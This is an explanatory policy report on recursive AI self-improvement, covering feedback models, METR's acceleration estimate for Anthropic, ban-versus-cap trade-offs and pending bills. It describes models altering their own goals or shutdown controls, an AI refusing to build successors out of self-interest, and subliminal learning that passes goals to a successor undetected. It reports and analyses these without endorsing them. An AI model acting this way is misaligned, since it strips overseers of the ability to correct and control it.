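Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 15 percent more productive, 80 percent of that benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 10 percent harder. Then *R* is 0.8 × 15/10, or 1.2. If further progress became 15 percent harder instead, *R* would be 0.8.

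The difference matters because it compounds. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company one point ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If research is fast, that lead multiplies by roughly *R* with each new generation of models. After ten generations, the lead is about six points if *R* is 1.2 and about a tenth of a point if *R* is 0.8.

Progress can be rapid even when *R* is below one. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, staff or chips speed up research without changing *R*. A new method can also cause a burst of progress, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* linked faster gains on three of four measures to the arrival of reasoning models. *R* can also rise above one without anyone noticing, because the early acceleration looks like ordinary progress. It can fall back below one as good ideas in a line of research run out. If companies learn enough from one another,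 *R* can be above one for the industry as a whole while it is still below one for every company.

The same model helps to compare rules. A compute cap mainly reduces the scale of research. This slows progress but may leave *R* unchanged, although computing power can also strengthen the feedback. A waiting period lengthens each round of feedback. If *R* is 1.5 and a round takes six months, a lead takes at least about 10 months to double. Adding a two-month wait raises this minimum to about 14 months, but the lead still grows. Requiring people to understand AI's work before using it would probably lower χ, and therefore *R*. A ban on using AI for research would reduce χ to zero if everyone obeyed it.

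In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) studied a narrower case, in which AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips do more research. They asked whether doubling the research effort would more than double the quality of the software. If so, progress would keep accelerating. They estimated this by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. For example, the computing power needed to run leading image-recognition programs fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research effort had grown, so fully automated research could produce dramatically better AI within months.

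Both analyses put the boundary at one, but Burtsev's number can exceed one while people still do much of the work. Eth and Davidson have the advantage of using real data, although researchers were also getting more chips during the period those data cover, which may explain some of the progress. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips and months-long training runs would slow the loop, but expect more efficient experiments to offset much of this slowdown. Nobody has yet measured *a* or σ directly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient to forecast the path of automated AI research.

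### Inside Anthropic for eleven weeks

The best evidence so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in while preparing to go public. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

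Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

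The shape of the acceleration is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a one-time jump at the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting acceleration. Only the scores of unreleased models rule that out, so a regulator who saw only released models might have missed the lasting acceleration.

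METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, along with its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, which would have helped anyone designing a compute cap.

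According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private August estimate of the speed-up was just below twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

A doubled pace does not show that *R* is above one, because METR compared the average rates of progress in two periods, and self-acceleration would mean that the rate kept rising. One year of scores on an imprecise index is too little evidence to tell whether it did.

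Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even holding AI progress at twice its earlier pace requires strong feedback. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and compute for experiments hasn't grown any faster, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (the square of two to three). Researchers are also using up the easier ideas faster, so AI has to keep helping more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current gain in labour productivity at around tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally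 report.

If that gain keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But she estimates the gain in labour by squaring the speedup in methods, so her estimate is very sensitive to that speedup. If AI has made methods improve only 1.5 times as fast, the gain in labour is a little over twofold. A speedup that small is plausible if, as Tadepalli argues, growth in research computing explains more than half of the acceleration.

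METR's finding makes a fast takeoff more likely than it seemed a year earlier, but rapid progress does not mean current models are already dangerous. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Why speed seems to settle the matter

A graduated limit depends on a regulator noticing when the limit is wrong and changing it, which could take, say, six months. Burtsev ran his model with several invented values for the strength of feedback to see how long AI would take to get from roughly human level to superintelligence.

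| Feedback | Time from human level to superintelligence | Six-month corrections possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 years | 144 |
| Weak, *R* always below one | 53 years | 105 |
| *R* slightly above one for a time | 12 years | 23 |
| Strong | 2.7 years | 5 |
| Very strong | 5 months | None |

The table's figures are not forecasts. Burtsev set the no-feedback case to reach human-level AI in 2050, which looks late after the progress of 2026. But the table shows why people who expect very strong feedback want a ban in force beforehand. A cap that was slightly too loose could lead to disaster before anyone could tighten it.

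A slow takeoff seems to favour graduated limits. If each improvement in AI does little to speed up the next, the regulator could correct a bad cap many times, and most mistakes would do limited damage. A ban would hold back medicine and other useful work for decades, perhaps to prevent an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway.

Both conclusions depend on a ban working equally well at any takeoff speed, which is doubtful because a fast takeoff raises the reward for cheating. A small secret lead can grow into a decisive one if *R* is above one and rivals obey the ban, but it fades if *R* is below one. Each side knows this, so suspicion alone is more likely to end a ban when takeoff is fast. A secret project would still have far fewer chips than a frontier company, which might give inspectors time to find it, but only if the inspectors were already in place.

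A slow takeoff would give governments time to negotiate a ban and learn how to enforce it. A delay like the 16 years it took to ratify the 150-kiloton treaty would be tolerable only if AI progressed slowly. More accidents might also happen while they were still small enough to recover from, and these could build support for stricter rules. But companies would have more time to weaken any limit, whether a ban or a cap.

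Both kinds of rule are harder to run when progress is fast, so the choice depends on which one fast progress would weaken more. A ban that is already in force and well monitored would probably hold up better in a fast takeoff than a cap that needs frequent changes, but a ban that governments have yet to negotiate might come too late to have any effect. Any overhang left by a ban that ended suddenly would also be more dangerous if AI progress can feed on itself.

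### How much risk would a ban remove?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff. In that case, relying on graduated limits adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, because the regulator can't adjust them in time. Supporters of a ban hope it would be certain to prevent this, but it is really only half as likely to work as they hope. The ban then removes

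0.20 × 10 × 0.50 = 1 percentage point of risk.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Risk removed | Higher value | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff (20 percent) | 5 percent | 0.25 points | 50 percent | 2.5 points |
| Added risk under graduated limits (10 points) | 2 points | 0.2 points | 30 points | 3 points |
| Chance that the ban works (50 percent) | 10 percent | 0.2 points | 90 percent | 1.8 points |

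Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can still support a ban if they expect graduated limits to fail badly in one. Others may expect a fast takeoff but oppose a ban because they don't believe anyone could enforce it.

New evidence can also change the answer. If METR's finding was twice as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a slow one, someone who gave a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance should now give it 33 percent. The ban would then remove about 1.7 points.

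The inputs also affect one another. A fast takeoff makes cheating more rewarding, so a ban with a 50 percent chance of working in general might have only a 25 percent chance when it is needed most, and would then remove half a point of risk. Stricter graduated limits would also narrow the gap. If a long wait and a tight compute cap reduced the added risk from 10 points to 5, a ban would again be only half a point better.

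The ban could do harm, which the example has so far left out. In a slow takeoff, it might give a less careful country the lead or deprive safety researchers of stronger models. If this raised the risk of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points, then given the assumed 80 percent chance of a slow takeoff, the expected harm would be 0.80 × 1.25, or one point, which would cancel the ban's whole advantage. A failed ban could also be worse than no ban if it drove research into secret laboratories. If failure added 5 points to the risk in a fast takeoff, the original one-point advantage would fall by half.

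Delay also counts against the ban. By Carlsmith's figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify about a year's delay for someone who counts only people alive today.

The added risk under graduated limits is probably the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on what very capable AI would do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) recalls joining a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. He says the suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that AI wouldn't take over much of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had imagined quite different outcomes. Two people could agree about takeoff speed and still disagree about whether the added risk was 2 points or 30.

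### Two developers and one button

Conitzer also analyses the choice as a game, because one developer's decision affects another's. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gets a benefit of 1. A start also causes expected damage *r*, which both developers suffer equally. The result depends on *r* and on whether a second start adds to the damage. It wouldn't if, for example, self-improvement were either bound to end in disaster or safe, no matter who started it.

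| Damage *r* | If a second start doubles the damage | If a second start adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The middle case on the left is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Starting leaves a developer 1/4 better off whatever its rival does, but if both start, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 it would get if neither did. A ban therefore needs penalties. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to lower a developer's payoff by more than 1/2 to outweigh the gain from starting.

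The bottom case on the right is the stag hunt that Carlsmith described, in which each side does best by matching its rival. Holding back makes sense for a developer if its confidence that its rival will also hold back is above 1/*r*. This threshold is about 67 percent when *r* is 3/2 and 10 percent when *r* is 10. Inspections that provide this confidence may matter more here than penalties.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both start. He compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit tiny candles, and now the shops sell only huge ones. Each expects the other to keep lighting candles out of habit, so both do. AI companies may likewise be racing towards self-improvement because they have always raced, even though the stakes have changed.

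The game shows that "others will do it anyway" is not a good reason for everyone to proceed. But both developers in the game have the same estimate of *r*, while real developers disagree about it. The game also leaves out graduated limits, which could let rivals take small steps and check on each other after each one. A fast takeoff also has no simple effect on *r*, because it could raise both the damage and the reward for getting there first.

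### Would AI choose to stop?

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an intelligence explosion might not happen even if it were technically possible, because a capable AI would have much the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have. The successor might not share its goals and might destroy it.

His example is an AI trained to make paper clips by bending metal, which comes to value the bending itself. It then builds a better version using the same system of rewards, but the new version discovers that casting metal is more efficient and comes to value casting. The original AI would see this version as a rival for its metal, even though people would consider it an improvement. Real training has gone wrong in a similar way. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. When researchers gave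 it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Whether an AI would stop depends on the order in which it learns to recognize this danger, to improve itself, and to make a successor share its goals. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest and controlling a successor's goals is the hardest. If he is right, an AI would refuse to improve itself until it had solved the alignment problem. He also thinks AI systems could cooperate to resist an arms race more easily than people can. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the choice were left to the AI.

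Developments since 2024 give little support to the argument that AI systems would refuse to build their successors. Claude now helps build its own successors, and progress has sped up. This evidence is not decisive, because today's models may lack the stable goals that the argument requires. But companies also decide what their models work on, and they could retrain or replace a model that refused.

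An AI may also find it easier to pass on its goals than the argument assumes. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a model might sometimes be able to influence a successor in ways people would struggle to detect. A model that expected this to work would have less reason to stop. If its goals differed from ours, passing them on successfully would be bad for us.

Salib does not treat his argument as a reason to avoid regulation, since AI could cause a catastrophe without improving itself. In the decision example, someone who found him persuasive might lower their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 20 to 15 percent, and the ban would then remove 0.75 percentage points of risk instead of one. Lowering the estimate much further would be unwise, because nobody has yet seen an AI refuse to improve itself.

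## How do current bills combine bans and graduated limits?

By early December 2026, legislators in Washington, Sacramento and London had proposed both bans and graduated limits. Most of the bills discussed here combine the two, and none is law. Some bans would end once a regulator was ready to review projects, and some graduated limits could become strict enough to act as bans. Summaries and news reports often leave out definitions and exceptions, so a court might read several of these bills more narrowly or broadly than their sponsors describe them.

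### Four bans

On September 28, 2026, CNBC reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes an approval-based ban on recursively self-improving models and on models that independently alter their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. That agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and auditors inside each frontier company would report to it.

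Khanna's ban applies to a model that improves itself, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover models that only help to build separate, later ones. If the law instead used OpenAI's looser sense of self-improvement, it would stop much of OpenAI's daily research. The criminal penalties in Khanna's summary leave the ban's scope unclear. They cover employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorized system, and an engineer who asks agents to run a training experiment may have done neither.

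Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban a level of capability. MeriTalk reports that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was operating and had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) dates the bill's unveiling to September 23. MeriTalk dates its introduction to September 3, which may be a misprint.

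Sanders's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill could therefore permanently ban a model that was only as good as people at many tasks, which partly supports Reason's complaint that it would outlaw existing AI. The pause covers advanced development in general, so it wouldn't matter whether a person or an AI had done the research. The same is true of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

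In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, probably in early September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill targets systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would also monitor and restrict the precursors of such systems. The definition is close to what people fear, but a developer can't confidently know before training whether a model will have this ability, so most of the restriction would in practice come from the rules on precursors. Sobel's is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law because it gets little parliamentary time and usually lacks government support.

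California's SB 11, introduced on December 7, 2026, is the only one of the four bills that is mainly about self-improvement and explicitly temporary. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes what is evidently the same bill, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology. Another McNerney bill would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. Early reports don't give SB 11's definition of self-improvement, the length of the pause or the conditions for ending it, and these will largely determine the bill's effect.

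### Limits that officials could tighten

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on the same day. The bill's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Becker wants to be able to cap explosive growth in capabilities and "to throttle it back" (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026).

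SB 27 combines several of the limits that researchers have proposed separately:

- a cap on the share of computing power a company may use to build more capable AI
- a minimum share for reducing risks
- a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research
- potentially, limits on how fast capability may rise, or on how high

Companies would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures. Dean and Larsen proposed similar accounting in November, but with reports every two weeks.

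Under California's SB 27, the state's emergency services office, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, would set the limits. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that companies would face a cap on computing power and a waiting period, and that the office would review and adjust both every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Both accounts can be true if the bill sets starting limits and requires findings only for later changes. But if every limit needs findings, SB 27 would at first only require companies to report, without restricting any research.

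The closest federal counterpart is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft about two weeks later. They haven't formally introduced it. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use.

One current bill is, according to Hashim and colleagues, the first federal bill to deal directly with self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require limits on what goes into developing frontier models, which could include computing power, and set minimum levels of "meaningful human oversight". With these powers,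 CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research without another vote in Congress.

The draft lets CAISI choose among tools but sets no numerical limits. One company might face a compute cap and another a rate limit, and a lenient CAISI might impose neither. Under the quoted wording, companies also specify the bounds they must obey. If CAISI couldn't reject a loose bound, the law would have the same weakness as the companies' own safety policies, which let each company choose its own threshold.

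Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. AI capability would grow about sixfold in those 18 months if it doubled every seven months, and about 23-fold if it doubled every four. Even if Congress passed the law in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be fully automated.

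### Blocking models instead of slowing research

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills are mainly about judging finished models. Like the SAFE AI Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. But they would leave the testing to independent organizations rather than government evaluators.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the time the SAFE draft appeared. The MONITOR Act requires approval only for releasing a model, so it would do little to limit self-improvement unless the conditions for approval also covered how the company had built the model.

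Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter duties for larger developers. The original bill would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored the original, has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined her version. Like MONITOR and SAFE, her version would not override stronger state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, it is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

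That change matters for California, because SB 27 could operate alongside any of the three federal bills. A company might need federal approval to release a model and also have to obey a state cap on the research for its next one.

Bills pending in the US Congress expire when its term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The California bills belong to a new two-year session that begins in earnest on January 4, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a new law. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

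### The provisions compared

A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the sponsors' summaries and early reports.

| Bill | What it restricts | Trigger | Who may relax it | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna, planned) | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own objectives or controls | None needed | New federal agency, once safeguards exist | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorized system | — |
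| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, introduced) | Superintelligence; meanwhile, advanced AI development | None needed | Congress for the ban; the pause ends once the agency has rules and a review process | Forced dissolution of companies; up to 20 years in prison | Apparently on enactment |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Sobel, introduced) | AI that can override human authorities and seriously damage UK security; its precursors | None needed | — | Large fines or prison | — |
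| SB 11 (McNerney, introduced) | Developing recursive self-improvement technology | None needed | — | — | January 1, 2028, by default |
| SB 27 (Becker, introduced) | Share of computing power used for self-improvement; early internal use of new models; possibly capability growth | Regulatory findings, at least for some limits | State emergency services office, every quarter | — | January 1, 2028, by default |
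| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, draft) | Capability growth, development inputs and automation without enough human oversight | A requirement from CAISI | CAISI | Civil penalties; liability for models' unintended actions | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, introduced) | Releasing an advanced model | Planned release | New Commerce regulator, by granting approval | — | — |
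| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Models judged dangerous | A government decision to block | New Commerce regulator | — | — |

The civil penalties in the SAFE row come from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The date for the two California bills is the usual effective date for state laws enacted in 2027. A bill can take effect sooner if it passes as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

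The bills differ most in what would happen if the regulator did nothing. Under the Khanna and Sanders bills, the restricted work would stay illegal. It could stay stopped for years if the agency had too few staff or a hostile president refused to set it up. Under the SAFE AI Act, companies could keep speeding up until CAISI imposed a limit. Under MONITOR, inaction would hold up a model's release but not the research done with it.

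### An experiment that runs overnight

Suppose that one evening a researcher at a frontier company asks a team of AI agents to find a better way to reward a model for good answers. The agents design an experiment, write the code, train several small models with different rewards and compare the results. In the morning, the researcher reads their report and decides whether to use the best method in the next frontier model.

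Whether SB 11 would allow this experiment depends on how the bill defines self-improvement. The experiment would be legal if the moratorium covered only AI that builds its successor without human involvement, because a person set the goal and decides what to adopt. If the moratorium covered any AI that does research towards better models, the experiment would be illegal no matter how few chips it used.

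SB 27 would not forbid the experiment itself, but the company would have to count the computing power towards its cap, and the agents could not use a model still in its waiting period. Suppose the company has the equivalent of a million H100 chips and the cap is 15 percent, the level Dean and Larsen studied. In a 30-day month, it could use 108 million chip-hours for capability work. If the experiment takes 600 chips for ten hours, including those that run the agents, it uses 6,000 chip-hours. The company could run 600 such experiments every night within the cap if it did no other capability work.

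Small changes to the experiment can reverse the results. The table assumes that SB 27's cap and waiting period are in force.

| Version of the experiment | SB 11 with a narrow definition | SB 11 with a broad definition | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use an older model, and a researcher reviews the results | Legal | Illegal | Legal within the cap |
| Agents use a model that finished training last week | Legal | Illegal | Illegal until the wait ends |
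| Agents adopt their own results and repeat the process every night for three weeks | Illegal | Illegal | Legal within the cap, unless the office has restricted automated research |
| Agents test a way to detect deception | Legal | Depends on any exemption for safety work | Legal, and may count towards the minimum for reducing risks |

The third version is the most worrying, and SB 27's cap and waiting period alone would not stop it. Three weeks of nightly runs would use only 126,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of one percent of the monthly allowance, and the monthly report would combine that total with all the company's other research. However, the emergency services office could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, for example by requiring human approval before agents act on their own results. This would add a narrow ban to the cap. A narrow version of SB 11 would stop the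 three-week loop immediately but let the company use all its chips for experiments that a researcher reviewed each morning.

California could use SB 11 to forbid closed loops and SB 27 to cap other uses of AI to improve AI systems, although the legislature would have to make the bills' definitions match. If SB 11 passed with a broad definition, SB 27's cap would matter mainly after the moratorium ended, when it could prevent a rush to catch up.

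### Objections to SB 27 and SB 11

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports parts of SB 27 but worries about its caps on the share of computing power. His concern is reasonable, since a percentage cap allows more computing power as a company buys more chips. The office could lower the percentage at its quarterly reviews, but only if it noticed the growth and was willing to act.

Mowshowitz somewhat reluctantly endorses SB 27. He would not have done so a year earlier, because he was too worried that the state would implement such a bill badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough that the state should take that risk. His earlier fear still seems justified, because the office would have to judge how fast AI was advancing from evidence that METR's researchers found hard to interpret even with access to Anthropic's internal data. Becker also said the cost of independent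 evaluation is still uncertain.

The requirement for findings protects companies from arbitrary limits, but companies could dispute the findings and propose alternatives while continuing their research. None of the early reports mentions a similar requirement for loosening a limit. If there isn't one, SB 27 would make limits harder to tighten than to loosen, when tightening should be easier because the technology may accelerate suddenly. The legislature could fix this by letting the office impose a temporary limit first and complete its findings afterwards.

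Becker says the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, but he did not name them. Mowshowitz points out that the bill would put those companies at a disadvantage, whereas critics often say such rules protect the biggest companies. The more serious problem is that the sixth company could run its overnight experiments without a cap, hire researchers who were tired of the restrictions, and use whatever the other five published or released. The state would also need a way to rank companies by speed, and the available measures can disagree by months of progress. A threshold based on computing power or capability would at least cover a sixth company as soon as it became comparable to the other five.

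SB 11 has the usual problems of a ban that covers only self-improvement. It would create an overhang when it ends, and without an exemption for safety research, researchers would lose AI's help with that work. A short pause with no conditions for ending it could also expire before researchers had learned enough to make continuing any safer.

Both bills would also be state laws. California has unusual influence because several frontier companies are based there. But their data centers are spread across many states and countries, and a company might try to move its most automated research elsewhere. Neither bill would bind Chinese developers. Bonta responds that California has to act because he doesn't expect Congress to pass such legislation soon.

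The political outlook is better than it was two years earlier, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a prominent AI safety bill. Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new measures, though not necessarily for these two bills. Mowshowitz expects AB 1, the milder bill, which would put evaluators inside frontier companies, to pass largely unchanged. Those evaluators could help check who started an overnight experiment, which model the agents used and whether anyone reviewed the result.
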